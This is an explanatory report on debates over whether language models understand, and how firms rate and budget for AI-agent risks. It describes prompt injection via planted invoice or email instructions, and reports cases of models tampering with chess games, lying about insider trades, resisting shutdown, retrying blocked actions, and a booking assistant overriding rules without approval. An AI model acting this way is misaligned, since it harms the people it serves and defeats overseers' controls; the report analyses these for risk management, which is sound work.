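# Doubts about whether language models understand, and how companies judge the risks of AI agents

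## Language models, agents and how companies rate their risks

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies now connect these models to email, databases and payment systems, so that a model's output can change a record or send money. A language model that can use such tools to take actions in software over many steps is called an AI agent. Many of the people who build, buy or secure agents think that the model inside only predicts text, understands nothing and has no goals. They also help decide what an agent may access or change, and how much their company spends on safeguards such as limited permissions, human approval, monitoring and backups. Their view of the model could therefore raise or lower that spending, and it is not obvious which.

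### From predicting text to taking actions

Training begins with an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which software cuts into tokens (whole words or parts of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers without technical training, gives an example: after "The study found that", a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women" and 5% on "men", with smaller shares for thousands of other tokens. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the right token would have been less of a surprise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formal version. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

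$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and the average runs over the texts in the collection. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the answers. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The pick is usually partly random, so one prompt can lead to different outputs on different days.

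Training on next-token prediction alone produces a base model, which treats an instruction as more text to continue. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on the same prediction task using instructions paired with good responses. People then rank several responses to one prompt, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. For mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, a checker can often replace the human judges, and the training rewards right answers. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now favour text that people rated well or that passed a check, rather than text that is simply common on the web.

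None of this lets a model look up today's weather in Vienna, another of Barolo's examples. To make that possible, developers train the model to write a short structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a weather function and "Vienna". Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The same process can move money if the function pays invoices instead.

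The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, distinguishes agents from other generative AI, which makes content for a person to use. An agent acts on other software without waiting for a person, often towards an objective that its users have only loosely specified. Humans still set the goals, constraints and permissions, according to a shorter explainer by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

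Connecting a model to tools also opens it to attack. An agent's instructions and the documents it processes both reach the model as text, so an attacker can plant a command in a document, a technique known as prompt injection. The agencies give the example of a phishing email containing text that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

Agents also fail when no one is attacking them. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) studied agents for Jira and Confluence, two common office programs, and found failures that were easy to miss: agents left out a required field, called a tool that did not exist, or stopped after one look at the data. They concluded that this happens because models learn to predict the next token, "not to act inside a specific API" (an API is the interface through which one program sends commands to another). They saw this as a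 reason to work on reliability, so they built five simulated office environments and trained agents with rewards that a program computed from the record of tool calls. They call the result a proof of concept and warn that writing such rewards by hand does not scale.

### Three doubts that people run together

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) collects several deflationary claims, which hold that a language model is less than it seems. Some researchers hold that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. One scholar thinks intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for a language model, and that it has more in common with a library or an encyclopedia. Those who doubt that models understand attribute the opposite view to the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users believed it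 understood them. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Doubt about understanding is easy to mistake for doubt about accuracy. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case that pulls them apart. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Another group then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the correct answer. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guess. Its original answers had been mostly right, and they had been right for a reason that had little to do with following an argument. (The reverse happens every day: a clerk who understands an invoice perfectly well types the wrong amount.)

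The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that language models "quite often make mistakes". They attribute this to training, which favours output resembling material that people rate highly and does not teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. A company can measure an agent's accuracy by running a thousand old invoices through it and counting the errors, but no comparable count would settle whether the agent understands what an invoice is.

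A finance director may accept that an agent reads invoices correctly and still conclude that the licence, integration work and supervision cost more than the clerks it replaces. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) lists a related bias that risk managers should avoid, the assumption that machine learning can solve any digital problem. Someone can reject that assumption on business grounds without having an opinion about what goes on inside a model.

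"AI is overhyped" can express any of these doubts, and they call for different actions. A manager who doubts an agent's accuracy has a reason to check its output. A manager who doubts that agents are worth their price buys fewer of them, and a company with few agents has less to protect, so a small safeguards budget there doesn't indicate neglect. Doubt about whether agents understand doesn't point to such an obvious action, so it can more easily make a manager either more or less cautious.

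### How a company rates a risk

Large organisations keep a risk register, a list of the things that could go wrong, with a rating and a responsible person for each. A widely available template comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) asks for a description of the risk, its likelihood, its impact, the planned response and what that costs, and an owner who answers for it. Likelihood and impact together give the exposure. In the simplest numerical form:

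exposure = likelihood × impact

A company can accept a risk, avoid it (for instance, by not using the agent), transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or mitigate it with safeguards. Risk managers call the risk before any safeguards "inherent risk" and the risk that remains after them "residual risk".

The six agencies describe a scenario similar to the invoice example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off because the logs show only normal activity by a trusted agent.

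The entry below adapts that scenario to a fictional company. It uses fields from the NIST documents, and its figures are made up. The agent receives invoices by email, matches them to orders and pays them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An attacker emails a false invoice containing a concealed instruction; the agent changes a supplier's bank details and pays the attacker |
| Weakness | The agent can both edit bank details and release payments of any size |
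| Likelihood before safeguards | 20% a year |
| Impact before safeguards | $400,000 |
| Exposure before safeguards | $80,000 a year |
| Safeguards | No permission to edit bank details; a clerk approves the first payment to any new account; the agent can release at most $50,000 a day; daily review of payments |
| Cost of safeguards | $30,000 a year |
| Likelihood after safeguards | 4% a year |
| Impact after safeguards | $50,000 |
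| Remaining exposure | $2,000 a year |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |

Two of these safeguards apply least privilege, the principle of giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. Paying invoices does not require the power to change bank details, so the agent loses that power. The agencies treat the principle as critical for agents because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They go further than the fictional company and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out paying invoices.

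On these figures, the safeguards reduce expected loss by $78,000 a year and cost $30,000, so the company should buy them. But the calculation depends heavily on the 20%, and a company that installed its invoice agent last spring has no long record of attacks on it. Quinn and colleagues recommend drawing on events at similar organisations and on expert judgement. This helps, but someone still has to choose a number.

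Suppose the manager instead estimates a likelihood of 5% for the same agent and attacker, and assumes that the safeguards cut the risk in the same proportion. Exposure falls to $20,000 and the safeguards save $19,500, which is less than they cost, so a manager who calculates correctly rejects them. The safeguards break even at a likelihood of about 7.7%. If the true likelihood is 20%, the company has underinvested, meaning that it spends less on safeguards than would minimise the sum of its expected losses and safeguard costs. A manager who estimates 40% buys every safeguard on the list and has a case for buying more.

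A company can also leave a risk off its register. Quinn and colleagues warn that whatever a company fails to identify at the start will be missing from all later analysis. Their template for a detailed risk record includes the source of the threat, with the prompt "with intent? with motivation?" in brackets. Their sample list of threat sources includes insiders, outsiders, software defects, system crashes and natural disasters, and gives the motivation for software defects as "n/a". An agent that does something nobody approved doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Someone who thinks of the agent as text prediction will probably record it as a software defect, if they think to record it at all, while someone who thinks of it as a digital employee may record it as an insider. The two entries would raise different questions about likelihood and suggest different safeguards.

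### From a description to a budget

The possible effect of deflationary claims on safeguards therefore runs through a chain with four links:

1. A description of the system changes what people in the company believe about it.
2. The belief changes the likelihood or impact that they write in the register, or whether they write an entry.
3. The rating changes what the company spends on safeguards.
4. Incidents happen, people explain them, and the explanations alter the description.

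Barolo argues that presenting models as conversational partners that "understand" and "reason" leads some researchers to trust the output too readily and others to dismiss the models as too complex or unreliable for serious work. This argument is about researchers and does not address what a security manager with either attitude would do.

The step from rating to spending has the most official support. NIST says that senior leaders allocate resources according to likelihood and impact, and that a risk strategy should make explicit the "risk perceptions that organizations routinely use" when they invest. This guidance describes how companies should work. Real budgets also depend on last year's budget, what auditors and insurers demand, and who argues most persuasively, so a changed rating may not change spending.

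There is still no settled vocabulary for describing incidents involving AI agents. In August 2026 an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classified this as "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported that, two months later, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling "rogue" agents. The advisory firm Sibenco, commenting on agents that had exceeded their intended limits during testing, rejected the term "rogue" in any human sense and pointed to weak containment, permissions and monitoring. Whether managers read that an agent pursued the wrong goal or that its permissions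 were too wide may affect how they describe the next agent.

The main hypothesis is that doubting whether language models understand leads companies to see less risk in AI agents and spend less on reducing it. A team that regards its invoice agent as autocomplete with a payment function may find it hard to imagine the agent doing anything surprising. The team might then put the risk at 5%, or not estimate it at all, and leave the agent's permissions broad because narrowing them takes work.

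The rival hypothesis is that the same belief leads companies to spend more on controls. If the agent understands nothing, it cannot be relied on to notice that an invoice is absurd or that a command in an attachment did not come from its employer, so a person should approve the payment. Mitchell and Krakauer report that AI researchers long took brittleness, the tendency to make unpredictable errors in unfamiliar cases, as a sign of missing understanding. A manager who accepts that connection has grounds to rate failures as more likely. Sibenco's commentary takes a similar line, denying that the agents were rogue in a human sense while treating instructions and safeguards inside the model as insufficient on their own.

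Both could be true in different companies, or even in one risk register. A manager may remove the agent from the list of threat sources because "it has no goals" and add it to the list of weaknesses because "it understands nothing". The effect on spending would then depend on which of these the manager takes more seriously. The belief may also change very little, because the people who talk about what language models are do not set the payment limits.

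## What "just prediction" and "no goals" imply about harm

A manager who enters a 5% likelihood of harm instead of 20% because "it only predicts text" is inferring what an agent can do from how its model works. The best-known critics of machine understanding, by contrast, argue that language models do harm partly because they understand nothing.

### The case against understanding and against goals

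*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between an expression and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. Formally, it is a set of pairs $(e, i)$ of expressions and intents, and understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. On this definition, a model trained only on text has nothing from which to learn the pairing, because its training data contains no $i$ and more text only adds more $e$.

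They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how one islander answers the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus sends the kind of praise that used to follow similar messages, and she takes it for a real answer. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to anything, and this ignorance makes it dangerous to rely on.

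The argument covers only systems "trained only on the task of string prediction", which is how Bender and Koller define a language model. They accept that a model could learn some meaning if its data linked text to photographs, or to signs of whether a message had succeeded. They also grant that a large collection of program code offers a weak version of this, because it includes tests that state which output a given input should produce. Developers of today's agents add human rankings, automatic checks of answers and the results of tool calls. Whether these supply enough of the missing communicative intent ($i$) is an open question that the 2020 argument does not answer.

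The slogan "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who describe a language model as stitching words together according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They write that its text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They also warn that models repeat and amplify the prejudices in their training text, can help extremist recruiters produce many messages easily, and can reveal personal details from their training data. They cite a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". People miss errors in fluent text because they assume that someone is accountable for it. Bender's doubts about understanding did not lead her to call for looser controls.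 She later told an audience at a Toronto children's hospital that the technology had almost no appropriate uses (Bender, 2023).

Most of these harms happen only if someone reads the model's output. An agent can do damage without a reader because its output goes straight to the software that pays the supplier.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate case against attributing goals to models. It points out that a current model does nothing until someone sends it a query, and that a prompt can make the same model play any number of characters. It compares the model to an accomplished actor, who can betray friends on stage without wanting to betray anyone. The point about queries is weaker for agents, because one instruction can set off hundreds of actions. The point about characters still applies, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model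 has one fixed set of desires across jobs.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what a language model does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes him as a leading source of the view it opposes. But Shanahan did not mean the description as a limit on what models can do. In the same passage, he finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems that are new to the model.

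### What "just" leaves out

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber accept that language models predict tokens, but object to the word "just". Their main argument is that a thing's function changes when its makers reshape it for a new use, but not through the new use alone. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company has kept the basic product much as it was, so on the philosophers' account it remains a liquid for displacing water. Developers do reshape language models after the initial training, so that they answer questions and follow instructions. The philosophers conclude that such a model has the function of answering questions as well as predicting tokens.

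An invoice agent could fall on either side of this line, though the supplier's money is gone either way. If the developer trained it with rewards for clearing invoices, it resembles Play-Doh, and "payer of invoices" describes it as accurately as "predictor of tokens". If a company only connected a general model to a payment system, it is closer to WD-40.

They also argue that the phrase explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice would both predict the next token. That fact would not explain why the baseball model could list the pitchers of the 1970s but would give poor advice on whisking an egg.

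Grzankowski, Downes and Forber write that if everyone believed models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why models might pose an existential threat, or how anyone could blame them for biased output. This may well be right about how people would think, and it is close to the main hypothesis about companies, but the conclusion doesn't follow logically. Bender, Gebru and colleagues thought that models had no grasp of meaning at all, yet in the same paper they traced biased output to those models and their training data.

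In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) challenge the wider view that models have no mental states of any kind. They examine two arguments for it. One is that if a model solves a problem but fails on a slight variation, it never had the ability. They reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the story is about Noah. So for someone rating a risk, a silly mistake on an easy task is poor evidence that an agent is too weak to do damage on a hard one.

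The other argument is that nobody needs to suppose a model believes or reasons, because developers trained it to predict tokens and it runs on matrix multiplication. This works only if explanations that mention tokens compete with explanations that mention beliefs, and are better. Often the two don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain a raised arm by nerve signals while a friend explains it by a wish to ask a question, and few people think one of them must be wrong. Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out reasoning either. Many texts contain arguments or sums, and the next token is sometimes the conclusion or the total.

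It is also hard to show that the token explanation is better, because it fits any output. *Deflating Deflationism* compares it to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which can account for anything people do but doesn't help predict it. The paper accepts, though, that training on human descriptions of feelings is probably a full explanation of why models report feelings. Its own position, "modest inflationism", allows talk of beliefs and desires only in a thin sense, roughly as internal states that represent something and help to produce behaviour. It also concedes that the theories of belief behind this position may be false. Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which sells language models, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's data.

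A company can assess the claim that an agent "only predicts tokens" without settling whether language models have minds. The description fits every possible output, so it can't be used to show that one output is less likely than another. It is true whether the agent pays the right supplier or the wrong one, and so gives the company no basis for putting the chance of a wrong payment at 5% or 20%.

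### Three ways to predict one machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how several descriptions of a machine can all be true at once. He considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves.

From the *physical stance*, the player would work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting a bishop move, but it is the right way to predict that an unplugged computer won't respond. From the *design stance*, the player would study the program and assume that each part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, such as checkmate, and works out the most rational move.

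By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent did better by treating the machine as if it wanted to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He claimed only that ascribing goals to the computer yielded good predictions when no other method was manageable, not that it really wanted anything. A player may also refuse to ascribe goals to it, he adds, "and accept its checkmates". The same person can switch between stances without contradiction, using the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it.

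Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further, arguing that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Dennett admitted that the argument had so far persuaded few people, and it has odd implications, such as that a thermostat believes the room is warm enough. Risk assessment needs only the more modest 1971 version.

Each stance shows different ways the invoice agent can fail. The physical stance shows that a power cut could stop it halfway through a payment run. The design stance shows that a supplier's new invoice layout may put a tax number where the agent expects an amount, and that the agent is open to prompt injection. The intentional stance shows that if a manager tells the agent to clear every invoice by Friday, and a missing order number blocks one of them, the agent may look for another way to clear it.

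Each stance also misses some problems. Predictions from design go wrong when a part breaks, and predictions from goals go wrong when the design is poor. Someone who says the agent is "only software predicting text" is speaking from the design stance and may have every fact right, but is also likely to leave the Friday problem off the register. Someone who thinks only in terms of goals can make the opposite mistake and expect an agent that "wants" to pay the correct supplier to notice that an invoice for printer paper comes to $90,000.

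### Harm without understanding

Suppose that an agent makes a destructive error, such as deleting a record or paying a stranger, once in 10,000 actions on average, and takes 2,000 actions a day. Over 30 days it takes 60,000 actions and makes about six such errors. If each action carries the same small chance of error, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one error})=1-(1-0.0001)^{60{,}000}\approx 0.998$$

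The company has a 99.8% chance of at least one destructive error within the month, and a better than even chance within four days. To bring the monthly chance down to 1%, the agent would have to err only about once in six million actions. Much of the risk comes from the agent's speed. A clerk with the same error rate who took 100 such actions a day would have about a 26% chance of an error in 30 days.

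The error rate here is invented, and treating errors as independent is a simplification. Real errors cluster, because one new invoice layout can cause errors on every invoice that uses it. If errors always came in runs of six, the agent would still average six a month, but the chance of at least one error in a month would fall to about 63%. The company would have more months without errors and some much worse months.

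The formula has no term for understanding. If understanding makes an agent more accurate, the measured error rate already reflects that, so an agent's lack of understanding gives a manager no reason to lower the rate. Doubt about understanding can be a good reason to raise the estimate. An agent may handle last year's invoices well by relying on clues as shallow as the verbal ones BERT used. It may then do worse on next year's invoices, in which case the measured rate would be too low.

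Lack of understanding does not limit skill either. Bender and Koller allow that if software that had learned only from text in each language came to translate accurately, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer cite AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as systems whose predictive ability is superhuman and whose form of understanding, if it is one, is alien to people.

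Some harms require understanding, so an agent that lacks it cannot cause them. For example, an agent concealing a fraud from auditors for a year would have to keep track of what the auditors had seen and what they would conclude from it. If the agent cannot do that, the company can rate this risk as low, but it should base the rating on a test of whether the agent can model what other people know. Most of the damage an invoice agent could do requires only a wrong output and permission to act on it, and the company decides whether to give that permission.

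### Where goals change the numbers

Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. Suppose two checks screen an agent's payments, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If the misses are independent, 1% of bad payments get past both checks. If both checks miss the same payments, 10% get through and the second check is useless.

Engineers call several failures with one shared cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teach that such failures can cancel the benefit of having a backup, and credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them since the 1970s. A standard way of estimating the effect, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes, splits each component's failures into a shared fraction β and an independent remainder. With a miss rate $q$ of 0.1 and a β of 0.2,

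$$P(\text{both miss})\approx \beta q+\big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2=0.02+0.0064=0.0264$$

About 2.6% of bad actions get past both checks, more than twice as many as if the checks failed independently. Shared causes account for three quarters of these misses, so adding more checks of the same kind helps little. A third check would lower the figure only to about 2.1%, whereas three independent checks would let through 0.1%. Engineers devised the method for hardware exposed to the same vibration, heat or bad maintenance, and the 0.2 is only an illustration.

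For the agent that makes six destructive errors a month, the results are as follows.

| Checks | Bad actions that get through | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| One | 10% | 45% |
| Two, independent misses | 1% | 6% |
| Two, shared fraction of 0.2 | 2.6% | 15% |
| Two, identical misses | 10% | 45% |

Several checks can miss the same error even when the agent has no goals. Two checks that run on the same language model, or rely on the same faulty log, will tend to overlook the same mistakes. But a random error, such as a misplaced decimal point, is no more likely to occur where the checks are weak than where they are strong, so it is often reasonable to treat the misses as roughly independent.

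A system that pursues an objective is different. If its training or instructions favour whatever gets invoices cleared, it will try another action when a check blocks one, because a blocked action clears nothing. Many of the bad actions it eventually completes will be ones that no check was designed to notice, so all the checks will have missed them for the same reason. The shared fraction may then be far above 0.2, which would make the company's 1% figure too low.

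Repeated attempts also make a check less effective. A random error usually meets a check once, so a check with a 10% miss rate stops it 90% of the time. If an agent answers each refusal with a new attempt, and the check judges each attempt independently with the same miss rate, the agent has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. This persistence doesn't require desire in any rich sense, and Dennett's chess computer already shows it on the board.

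The objective can also come from outside the agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker wants the money and has studied the company's controls, and the agent only has to follow the attacker's instructions. An agent's lack of goals can therefore justify a low risk rating only if nobody who can email the agent has harmful goals either.

Whether a model has goals therefore matters more to a risk assessment than whether it understands anything. If it has no goals, and the calculation leaves out attackers, a company has some reason to multiply the miss rates of its checks and trust the result. If the model does have goals, a company that trusts this result will believe it is several times safer than it is.

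### The dispute over evidence of goals

Researchers have looked for goals mainly by giving models a task and an improper way to succeed at it. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, review this research. In one experiment, models played against a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the program. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74% of games and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 8%. A model running a simulated share portfolio traded on inside information and gave its manager a false explanation. Other models sometimes resisted an instruction to shut down before they had finished their mathematics problems.

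Summerfield and colleagues think such behaviour is possible in principle. Developers train many models with rewards, and much research shows that a loosely specified reward can produce behaviour that scores well but defeats the developers' purpose. Agents also adopt intermediate aims that nobody gave them. These are usually harmless, such as downloading a software library to finish a programming task.

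They criticize the quality of the evidence for "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compare it to the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and the story became famous, but nobody had counted the combinations that made no sense. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded the exchanges between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's best-known "sentence" was sixteen signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

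Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on models. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 deceived a gig worker into helping it, but a researcher had suggested the gig-work service and operated the browser. In a study of whether models hide their abilities, the researchers told them to, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. The chess researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, but these could have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the finding about o3. They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the sinister stories told about results. It sounds alarming when a model wavers between contradictory orders to finish its problems and to shut down, but no one would worry if the orders were about which of two desserts to choose.

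These are good reasons not to copy a percentage from a laboratory test into a risk register. The scenarios often put the model under strong pressure and removed its honest options, and the models tested are now well behind those that companies use. The criticisms are much weaker evidence that agents are safe. Summerfield and colleagues say that a model which merely follows instructions is less worrying, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do". That is true when one trusted person writes all the instructions, but an invoice agent reads text from strangers all day, so an attacker would want it to be fully compliant. The company using it may also give it conflicting orders, such as to clear every invoice by Friday and never to pay one without an order number.

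The comparison with an actor has a similar limit. It shows why a model that plays a blackmailer in a fictional company may not behave like one when it pays invoices. But paying invoices is also a role, and in that role the agent spends the company's real money.

Nim's case is evidence against inferring "it has no goals" from "it has no language". Sceptics argued, correctly, that Nim had learned no grammar. On their account, he had learned only that a flurry of signs tended to bring food, so he was still signing to get the orange. Summerfield and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to collect its reward.

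The evidence from 2026 includes failures with and without an apparent objective. The office agents that Vissa and colleagues studied seem to have simply made mistakes. The Australian gym-booking assistant broke the rules while pursuing its task, in a scenario that no researcher had written. That incident proves that this can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the limits of a single incident with a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. Only a pattern of calls could distinguish cheating from a mistake.

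A company can look for such a pattern in its own agent by logging every attempt, including those its checks block, and seeing whether the agent stops after a refusal or tries variations. It can also measure how far its checks overlap by running them on 1,000 actions it knows are bad. If each check misses 100, about ten will get past both if the checks fail independently, and about 26 if the shared fraction is 0.2. The result will hold for errors that resemble the sample, but an agent or attacker that searches for gaps may find some that the sample does not contain.

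## Who doubts that language models understand

The belief that a language model understands nothing can affect a company's safeguards only if people in the company hold it, and nobody knows how many do. Researchers have answered survey questions about understanding and intelligence, but pollsters have mostly asked developers whether they trust AI output. They have mostly asked executives how they use AI and what it has done for their firms.

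### Researchers

The almost even split among language researchers that Mitchell and Krakauer mention comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP) conducted in May and June 2022. Michael and colleagues asked whether respondents agreed that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 people who completed the survey, they analysed the answers of the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field. Among those who took a side, 51% agreed. When the statement concerned a model that could also learn from images or other data, 67% agreed.

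The statement is about what a model could one day do, so a respondent could agree and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but about 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Weighting the American answers at 35% would lower the overall 51% to roughly 45%, although the association's members and recent authors are not quite the same population.

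Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked people in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields whether they agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025). Of the 303 who completed the survey, about 71% disagreed, including 31% who disagreed strongly. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed, while 56% of students thought the systems were intelligent. Only 59 respondents worked in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of people who build agents for companies.

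The 71% who denied that current systems are intelligent did not all say that the systems lack understanding. When Højer and colleagues asked in the same survey which abilities current systems lack, 59% of respondents chose reasoning and 54% chose generalisation, but only 36% chose language understanding. At least a third of all respondents therefore denied that the systems were intelligent without saying that they lacked understanding. Only 32% chose "goal achievement", defined as accomplishing set objectives, which is different from having goals of one's own.

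The 36% is probably too low, however. Only 53% said that current systems lack embodiment, meaning a place in the physical world, although ChatGPT has no body. Many people seem to have left a box empty for some reason other than thinking that systems had the ability. The 2022 statement was also about what a model could ever do, while the later question was about what existing systems lack. The two figures therefore can't establish that anyone changed their mind, although Højer and colleagues see the 36% as a change from the even split of 2022.

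Højer and colleagues also gave the researchers they surveyed a list of living things and machines and asked which were intelligent. Systems based on language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Agents got slightly fewer votes than chatbots, although their tools let them do much more damage.

### Developers

The largest survey of developers, with 30,903 responses this year, comes from Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer website for programmers. Stack Overflow asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow". The 14,304 people who answered this question chose from six options.

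| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow counts everyone who expressed some trust, 87% in total, and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025. Much of the increase probably comes from the new answer options. In 2025, developers said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. Someone who trusts only what they can check counts as trusting in 2026, but could reasonably have answered "distrust" in 2025.

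The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% in 2024. Over the same year, the share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33%, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. The developers seem to have judged the tools by their own experience. ADTmag describes output that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes time, and ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reports that 45% complained that AI-generated code made debugging slow.

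Another survey from the summer of 2025 seems to point the other way. Clutch, a marketplace for business services, polled 800 senior developers, and 53% said that language models could already code better than most humans, Tao (2025) reported that August in *More than half of developers say ‘LLMs can code better than humans’*. According to TechRadar's *Are you better at coding than an AI?*, 59% of the developers admitted to relying on AI-generated code that they did not fully understand, and only 14% named inaccuracy as a worry. The 53% figure compares models with most humans, who can't program, so it doesn't show that developers rated models above themselves, although TechRadar's headline implies that they did.

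Even if the respondents meant most programmers, the two surveys would not contradict each other. A developer can rate a model above the average colleague and still refuse to release its code without reading it, and many companies also review code written by excellent human programmers. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) reports similarly mixed views among 131 software professionals. About 88% rated language models very or extremely effective at improving their coding efficiency, but participants also complained of inaccurate output and a poor grasp of context. The questionnaire covers uses, advantages, limitations and whether people would put generated code into production without human validation, but it has no question about whether a model understands code.

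### Security staff and executives

No survey seems to have asked security staff, risk officers or executives whether they think a language model understands anything or has goals, though one may exist that is hard to find. Several studies address related questions.

Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, analysed answers from 2,102 people in 116 countries to a spring 2025 survey of executives, and report that 76% saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. This is weak evidence that managers don't usually think of agents as mere text prediction, because "coworker" describes a role. A manager may plan to supervise an agent like a junior employee and still believe that it understands nothing. Asked about AI's present role in the organisation, only 11% said that it acted as a colleague, and 10% said that AI systems had decision-making authority.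 Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, sponsored the research.

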